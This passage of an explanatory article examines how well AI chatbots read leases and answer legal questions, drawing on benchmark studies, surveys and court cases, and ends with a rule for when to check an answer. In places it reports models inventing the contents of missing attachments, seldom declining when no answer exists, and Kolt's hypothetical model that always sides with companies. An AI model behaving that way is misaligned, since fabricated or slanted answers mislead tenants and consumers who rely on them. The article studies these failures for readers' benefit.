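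In criminal law, 15 to 22 percent of responses did the reverse, citing the governing provision but choosing the wrong option. Readers therefore still need to check what the article says, even when a model has cited the right one.

On one inheritance question, Gemma chose the correct option in all five runs but never cited the governing provision, article 1146 of the Civil Code. It cited articles 1101, 1122 and 1123 in one run and 1103, 1129 and 1130 in another. Seven of the ten possible pairs of runs had no article in common. A user can check for this pattern by asking a question several times. If the answer stays the same while the cited authorities keep changing, those authorities probably don't determine the answer.

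Liao also added a sentence to the civil-law prompt allowing the models to omit any article number they weren't sure of. Three of the models then cited articles in about 5 percent of responses, down from between 71 and 90 percent, and their accuracy changed by less than one point. Qwen also cited articles less often, and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Naming an article had evidently done little to help most of the models answer correctly.

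These results probably overstate the problem for someone who pastes in a lease. A model with the lease in its prompt can copy the clause number, but Liao's prompts included no statutes, so the models had to produce article numbers from memory. Many lawyers know a rule without knowing its number. When Liao asked directly for the governing provision and allowed three attempts, three of the four models found it for only 5 to 7 percent of the civil-law questions. The four-option format also lets a model reach the right answer by eliminating the others, and strict marking may have rejected some relevant provisions. None of the four models tested was a leading model of 2026.

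### What retrieval changes

If a model misremembers the law, retrieving it may help, depending on what the search system finds and what the task requires.

Vaddi tested nine small or older models on existing legal benchmarks, with and without three retrieved passages. In ContractNLI, a model must decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. CaseHOLD is the test on court opinions that Arvin used with the case names changed. The table shows average accuracy with two kinds of search, one that matches words and one that matches meaning.

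| | No retrieval | Word search | Meaning search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | 57.0% | 62.7% | 61.9% |
| CaseHOLD | 53.7% | 45.6% | 45.0% |

Retrieval raised scores by about 5 points on ContractNLI and lowered them by about 8 on CaseHOLD. The kind of search made almost no difference. The retrieved passages came from other examples in the same benchmarks, not from the law that governed the question. For the tenant's question, this would be like adding clauses from three other people's leases. Such passages might show the model what these questions look like, but they might also mislead it, particularly on CaseHOLD, where it has to tell one precedent from another. Vaddi suggests that the extra text was mostly noise on CaseHOLD.

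Some of the gain on ContractNLI may come from a higher token limit rather than from the passages. Vaddi allowed the models twice as many tokens for their replies in the retrieval runs. One model, Nemotron, often gave replies on ContractNLI that the grading program couldn't interpret, and the extra tokens may have helped it give a usable answer.

Zubaer and colleagues had seven open models write legal opinions on 81 exam cases, with and without statutes retrieved from a collection of German federal and Bavarian law. Three of the seven also graded every opinion from 0 to 100 against a reference solution, and each opinion's final score was the median of the three grades. Across eight search methods, the largest improvement for any model was 4.1 points, and three of the seven models didn't improve significantly with any method.

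Poor searching was part of the reason, since even the best method found only 24 percent of the provisions in the reference solutions. The researchers then gave the models 91 percent of the provisions directly, and scores rose by 2 to 6 points, with GPT-oss-120B going from 29.8 to 35.6. When three of the models received only the names of the provisions, their scores barely changed, so the improvement came from the wording of the law. Even when given the text of nearly all the relevant provisions, no model cited half of them.

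This benefit is much smaller than in Zheng and colleagues' housing-law test, where statute passages raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 23.5 points. A single statute can settle a yes/no question about eviction, but writing an exam opinion requires identifying dozens of provisions, deciding how they fit together and applying them to the facts, and having the text helps with only part of this.

Models that could recite German statutes from memory also wrote much better opinions, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across all 32 models. But stronger models tend to be better at both tasks, so this doesn't show that memorising statutes improves the writing. No human examiner graded the opinions. The two best writers, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 76 and 67 without retrieval. They weren't among the seven models that received the statutes, and might have made better use of them than those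 seven did.

### When the document is missing or silent

Sometimes a lease fails to upload and the model receives only the tenant's question. The model should then say that it didn't receive the lease. If it answers anyway, the answer may well be right, and the tenant will have no reason to suspect that the model hasn't read the lease. The models Arbel and Hoffman tested were often right when given only a contract's title and a description of the dispute.

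*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a set of 500 test prompts, some of which refer to attachments that aren't there. A model fails if it invents the missing content. The tenant can try a similar test by asking about "the attached lease" with nothing attached.

A related test gives models documents and questions about things the documents don't mention. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) uses people and things that don't exist, so any specific answer must be invented. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports the best result for each of 35 models across several settings. With documents of about 32,000 tokens, only seven models invented answers to fewer than 10 percent of such questions. GLM 4.5 did best, at 1.2 percent. With 200,000 tokens, every model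 invented answers to more than 10 percent.

Larger models did not consistently invent fewer answers. With the shorter documents, the three versions of Llama 3.1, from smallest to largest, invented answers to 40, 50 and 27 percent of the questions. Longer documents could also raise the rate sharply. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation* reports that GLM 4.6 invented answers to 10 percent of these questions with short documents and 79 percent with longer ones. These models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better. But tenants and small businesses would most like to rely on a model's account of a contract when it is long and has many schedules.

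Some models decline often whether or not there is a correct answer, so counting how often a model declines is not enough. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the option of not answering. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined, the Claude models declined on 36 to 49 percent of questions, and ChatGPT Astra declined on 63 percent. The researchers then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, so the models should have declined far more often. Their rates rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 at most. For six of the eight models, the increase could have been due to chance.

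Even if Astra had the largest increase, it would have declined to answer 74 percent of the questions without a correct answer and 63 percent of those with one, so declining would be very weak evidence that the correct answer was missing. These questions tested scientific knowledge, though, and a model that lacks this knowledge can't detect that the right answer is missing. It should be easier to detect that a lease has no clause about pets.

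More reasoning may not solve the problem. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, which found that training models to reason made them worse at declining unanswerable questions.

Giving the model an explicit way to decline should help, such as ContractNLI's "not mentioned" option. Kolt's yes/no questions had no such option. Khan and Bhuyan told four models built from the same base model to reply "I don't know" when the passages weren't enough to answer the question. The share of questions declined ranged from 15 to 52 percent across the models, so the instruction doesn't set a uniform standard.

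The tenant can also include a question with a known answer. If the lease has no clause about a swimming pool, the tenant can ask for the pool opening hours in the lease. An answer that gives hours shows that the model will invent terms for this lease. Even if the model correctly answers that there are none, the question was easy, and the model may still miss a real clause about something else. If it answers that the lease doesn't mention subletting, the tenant should search the lease for "sublet", "assign" and "share possession" before believing it.

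## Deciding when to rely on a model's legal answer

People can test whether a model's answer depends on their lease by deleting clauses and repeating the question, but few will do this each time they want to know something like whether they can keep a cat. They have to decide which answers to check and which to accept. A model's overall accuracy can mislead them, even though it is the obvious guide.

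### Why a good average can mislead

When Arbel and Hoffman hid clauses from six models, the models predicted 93.6 percent of the standard terms and 59.8 percent of the unusual ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions at those rates, and 900 of them concern standard terms:

0.9 × 93.6 + 0.1 × 59.8 = 90.2 percent correct

The model makes about 98 mistakes, 58 on standard terms and 40 on unusual ones. Only a tenth of the questions involve unusual terms, but they account for 41 percent of the errors. A developer could truthfully advertise 90 percent accuracy even though two in five people with an unusual term in their document would get a wrong answer.

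The models weren't given the decisive clause, so these rates illustrate what happens when a model answers from what such documents usually contain. They don't measure how often a model errs when the clause is in its prompt.

People often ask about a clause because it looks odd, so more than a tenth of real questions may be about unusual terms, which would lower overall accuracy.

| Questions about unusual terms | Overall accuracy | Share of errors from unusual terms |
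|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.2% | 41% |
| 30% | 83.5% | 73% |
| 50% | 76.7% | 86% |

The model's answer can help a reader decide whether to check it. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each with a standard and an unusual answer, and 10 percent of the terms are unusual. The model then gives the standard answer about 882 times and is right 842 times, or 95 percent. It gives the unusual answer about 118 times and is right only 60 times, or 51 percent, so it makes sense to read the clause before relying on a surprising answer. The 40 people wrongly told that their term was standard are in a worse position, because their answers look just like the 842 correct ones.

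### A model that always sides with the company

Kolt imagined an extreme version of this problem. A model trained on consumer contracts, most of which favour companies, might learn to give the company-friendly answer to every question. In the GPT-3 study, 110 questions concerned terms that favour the company and 45 concerned terms that favour the consumer. Such a model would score 71 percent on those 155 questions while getting all 45 questions about the consumer-friendly terms wrong.

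GPT-3 got 119 of the same questions right, or 77 percent. The two totals are only six points apart, so they don't show how much better GPT-3 is at recognizing consumer rights. Kolt therefore recommends reporting recall, the share of cases of a given kind that a model finds. For consumer rights, recall is 60 percent for GPT-3 and zero for the imagined model.

GPT-3 clearly didn't behave like the imagined model, and Kolt doesn't suggest that any real model does. The argument is still useful because it shows how bad a model with a respectable score could be for consumers. People are also unlikely to discover the mistakes. A customer who is wrongly told "you can't get a refund" will probably never ask for one, whereas a customer who is wrongly told "you can" will find out when the company refuses.

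Kolt also worries that the bias could grow over time, and calls this compounding bias. If companies used a biased model to draft their terms, the new terms might favour them even more than the old ones. The companies would publish these terms online, developers would collect them as training data, and the next model would learn a stronger bias.

There is little evidence for this loop. Kolt compares it to a finding that a code-writing model produced more bugs when its prompt contained buggy code. That finding shows that a model can copy flaws from its prompt, but not that successive models get worse through training. The loop also requires developers to leave model-written contracts in the training data, though Kolt notes that such text is getting harder to detect. Company lawyers were drafting one-sided terms long before they had language models, so a model may not make them much more one-sided.

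If the loop did occur, ordinary test scores might not show it. As more contracts favoured companies, a model that expected company-friendly terms would be right more often, so its average score would rise even as the remaining consumer rights became rarer and easier to miss. Researchers would have to track recall on consumer rights to notice the problem.

### What people would do without the model

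One reason to rely on a model is that few people read their contracts. Ayres and Schwartz (2014), in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, cite a study that tracked 45,091 households on 66 software sites. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and those who did spent too little time on it to read more than a small part. The company PC Pitstop once offered a $1,000 reward in its licence to anyone who read that section and got in touch, and it took four months for a user to claim it.

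People who haven't read a contract still have beliefs about it, based on similar deals, conversations with friends and past dealings with the company. Ayres and Schwartz surveyed 242 Facebook users about the site's terms to see how accurate such beliefs are. Many of the terms were at least as good as users expected, but several were worse than a majority expected. For example, users overestimated the privacy of their "public" posts.

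This mistake, which Ayres and Schwartz call term optimism, is the opposite of the one Kolt's imagined model makes. Someone who assumes the best without reading the contract might be better informed after asking a model that predicts the worst, even if the model wasn't given the contract. But the same model would mislead people about the terms that are better than they expect. The survey is also more than a decade old and covers only one company, so it can't show which mistake is more common today.

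Ayres and Schwartz argue that companies have a reason to correct customers who expect too little, because pessimism reduces sales, but no such reason to correct customers who expect too much. By the same logic, a shop will readily tell a hesitant buyer that its returns policy is more generous than a chatbot said, but it has much less to gain from doing so after the sale.

A fair comparison also has to include the help people can actually get. Without a chatbot, many low-income Americans would realistically have to guess at the answer. A 2022 report by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans get no help or not enough help with 92 percent of their civil legal problems.

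Professional help is not always better than a model's. Lawyers predicted fewer of Arbel and Hoffman's hidden clauses than the models did. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), a human expert and several models each wrote an email advising a client with a consumer complaint, and the expert's email scored lowest. This was only one task, though, and it mainly called for familiar advice, such as sending a legal notice, ringing a consumer helpline and filing a case online. A model can give that advice without reading a contract.

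The choice of model also matters a lot. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in *Pub-LawBench* with simple prompts, without the search systems or agents that lawyers might use. One task was to detect unfair clauses in terms of service.

| Model | Accuracy on unfair terms |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3% |
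| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.3% |

Four small open models all scored exactly 2.0 percent, probably because their replies were unusable, so the scores are a poor measure of how well those models read. But the commercial models differ enough that a result for one chatbot may not apply to another.

A lawyer can also ask about facts that a client forgot to mention. *LexPilot* (2026) gave 16 undergraduates two minutes to look at the facts of a real Chinese civil case, then took the material away and had them write to a legal assistant for advice. The eight law students included 86.6 percent of the details that experts considered key to the dispute, compared with 68.1 percent for the eight students without legal training, whose messages were of similar length.

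The groups were small, and people probably remember their own disputes better than a stranger's. Still, the result suggests a limit to what uploading a document can achieve. A tenant who uploads the whole lease can still easily forget to mention giving notice by text message when the lease requires a letter.

### Whether people trust and check the advice

Most people in Britain say they have some trust in what chatbots tell them about the law. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025, asking each about two randomly chosen topics out of six. On legal matters, 69.0 percent trusted chatbots at least somewhat, but only 18.7 percent trusted them very much. Chatbots ranked below experts, online search, and friends and family, but above newspapers and social media.

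These figures probably overstate trust in the general population. About 93 percent of the sample had used a chatbot, compared with 58 percent in an Ipsos survey for the BBC in 2026, and people who used chatbots every week were much more likely to trust them. The question was also about legal information in general. Someone might reasonably trust a chatbot to explain what a deposit is, but not the terms of their own lease.

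Some people prefer a model's advice to a professional's, according to a 2025 study by Schneiders and others cited in *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026). To learn what people do with the advice, Owens and colleagues searched six Reddit forums for posts from January 2023 to January 2026 and narrowed 10,289 candidates to 153 first-person accounts of using AI for a real legal matter.

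Users reported independently checking the output with another model, an authoritative source or a professional in only 17.3 percent of the accounts. In 19.6 percent, the user asked Reddit for feedback in time to act on it, and 13.1 percent mentioned false law or invented citations. One user nearly failed to serve papers on a defendant because the model had made up a court's address.

People may check an answer without mentioning it in a post, so Owens and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound. But some of the checking they found was weak. Fifteen accounts, more than half of those with independent checks, described comparing several models' answers. This can catch an invented citation, since two models are unlikely to invent the same one. It is much less useful for interpreting an unusual clause, because models tend to make the same mistake.

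A person who asks other people for a second opinion on a clause will get a more relevant one from a legal forum than from a technology forum, but may get no reply. In the legal forums, 65.9 percent of replies discussed the substance of the legal problem, compared with 11.3 percent in the technology forums. But posts in the legal forums received only 2.5 replies on average, against 38.4 in the technology forums, where supportive replies outnumbered sceptical ones.

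In 77.1 percent of the accounts, people used AI to write letters or other documents, and they often judged the AI by whether the letter worked. One landlord reportedly waived a fee within minutes of receiving a letter that cited the law. Hoffman's blog post *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* describes a New York tenant who complained that the laundry machines had been broken for two years. Days later, the landlord raised the rent from $1,389 to $1,395. The tenant had ChatGPT draft a letter calling the increase retaliation, and got the machines fixed.

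These results are real benefits, but weak evidence that the model got the law right. A landlord may give in because a formal letter makes the tenant seem likely to cause trouble. Someone whose letters have worked may then trust the model's reading of a lease too much. People are also more likely to post about a letter that worked than about one the landlord ignored.

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

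Under an American doctrine called the duty to read, courts presume that people who sign a contract have read, understood and accepted it, unless there was fraud. Ayres and Schwartz's account of the doctrine implies that a tenant who relied on a chatbot's wrong summary of a lease is normally still bound by the lease.

A client who gets bad advice from a lawyer can at least complain to a regulator or sue. Lawyers also have to check what AI gives them. The American Bar Association advised in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), 18 of the 45 cases cited to the English High Court did not exist. The client had done the research, partly with AI tools, and the solicitor had not checked it. The judges called it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on a client for legal research.

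People who use a general-purpose chatbot have much less protection. Kolt wrote in 2022 that users generally bore responsibility for a model's mistakes, citing Google's open model BERT, whose licence limits the developer's liability. American rules generally prohibit non-lawyers, including AI companies, from giving legal advice, but it is unclear how they apply to a chatbot's answers. In 2026, Owens and colleagues said that the liability of AI providers was still uncertain and that the rules on legal advice differed from place to place.

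Developers' terms can also shift responsibility to the user. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services for tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A tenant who asks ChatGPT what to do about an eviction notice and acts on the reply alone may be breaking those policies.

A customer may have a better claim if the wrong answer came from a company's own chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger they could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, contrary to the airline's written policy. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and awarded the passenger damages, even though the correct policy was on the same website. The decision concerned a company misdescribing its own terms, so it is little help to someone who asked an unrelated chatbot about those terms.

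### A rule for deciding what to check

Because the user will probably bear the loss, the decision to check an answer comes down to comparing two costs. It is worth checking when

probability of a wrong answer × loss if it is wrong > cost of checking

Suppose finding and reading a clause takes £5 worth of time, and having a lawyer review it costs £200. The table shows how large the possible loss must be before each check is worth its cost. It assumes that the check always catches a mistake. It also uses the error rates from the hidden-clause experiment, which are probably too high for a model that has the whole contract.

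| Type of term | Chance of error | Read the clause if the loss would exceed | Pay a lawyer if the loss would exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.4% | £78 | £3,125 |
| Unknown, with one in ten unusual | 9.8% | £51 | £2,045 |
| Unusual | 40.2% | £12 | £498 |

The gap between the rows matters more than the exact amounts. An unusual term is worth checking at about one-sixth of the loss that would justify checking a usual one. Even if a model with the clause in its prompt were wrong only 1 percent of the time, reading the clause would still be worthwhile for losses above £500, which is less than many deposits.

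People judging the stakes should consider whether they can undo the result as well as how much money is involved. A wrong answer about a streaming subscription might cost one monthly payment. If a tenant stops paying rent because of a wrong answer, the landlord may start eviction proceedings before the tenant discovers the mistake. Deadlines need particular care because missing one can end a good claim. Hoffman quotes an insurance lawyer who complains that AI output contains "little or no reference to procedural rules".

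It also matters whether the other side has a lawyer. In the Reddit accounts, users reported a good outcome in 9 of 18 disputes against a person without a lawyer and 8 of 31 against a person with one. The difference could be due to chance, since there were few disputes, and the outcomes are self-reported. But an opponent with a lawyer is more likely to notice a mistake in the user's reading of the contract and take advantage of it.

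People without legal training can often guess how unusual a document is. Handwritten changes, a separate list of special conditions and a long negotiation each suggest that the parties departed from the usual form. An odd arrangement, such as renting a flat from an employer, does too. A large company's online terms are more likely to be typical, although even Microsoft's contain an unusual promise to notify customers of changes.

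Some answers are easier to check than others. A notice period is a number, so the tenant can compare the answer with the clause in seconds. An answer about "reasonable wear and tear" is much harder to check, because finding the phrase in the lease doesn't settle whether a stained carpet counts. Arbel and Hoffman point out that parties sometimes choose vague wording because they couldn't agree on anything more precise. In that case even a careful reader can't find a definite answer in the text, and a confident answer from a model should arouse suspicion.

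Hoffman predicts that companies will respond to customers' use of AI by giving vaguer reasons for refusing claims and setting stricter procedural requirements. If Hoffman is right, it will become easier for people to check what they must do to make a claim but harder to check whether it will succeed.

These considerations lead to a graded rule:

| What is at stake | Typical document with a clear clause | Unusual document, or a vague or missing clause |
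|---|---|---|
| Little, and easy to undo | Accept the answer | Read the clause and the text around it |
| A sum that would hurt to lose | Read the clause before acting | Read the whole document, then ask an adviser about anything unclear |
| A home, a job, a large claim or a court deadline | Read the clause and confirm the answer with a lawyer | See a lawyer before acting |

Here, "reading the clause" means doing the checks for a single answer, including searching the rest of the document for anything that overrides the clause. Users should treat a question as one row more serious if the answer is that they have no right to something they want, because a wrong "no" is easy to accept. They should also do this if they can't tell whether the model received the whole document.

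Many people can't afford a lawyer. They can try a legal aid office or an advice centre, and use the model beforehand to list the relevant clauses and prepare questions. If no help is available in time, they should read every clause the model relies on and confirm any deadline with the court.
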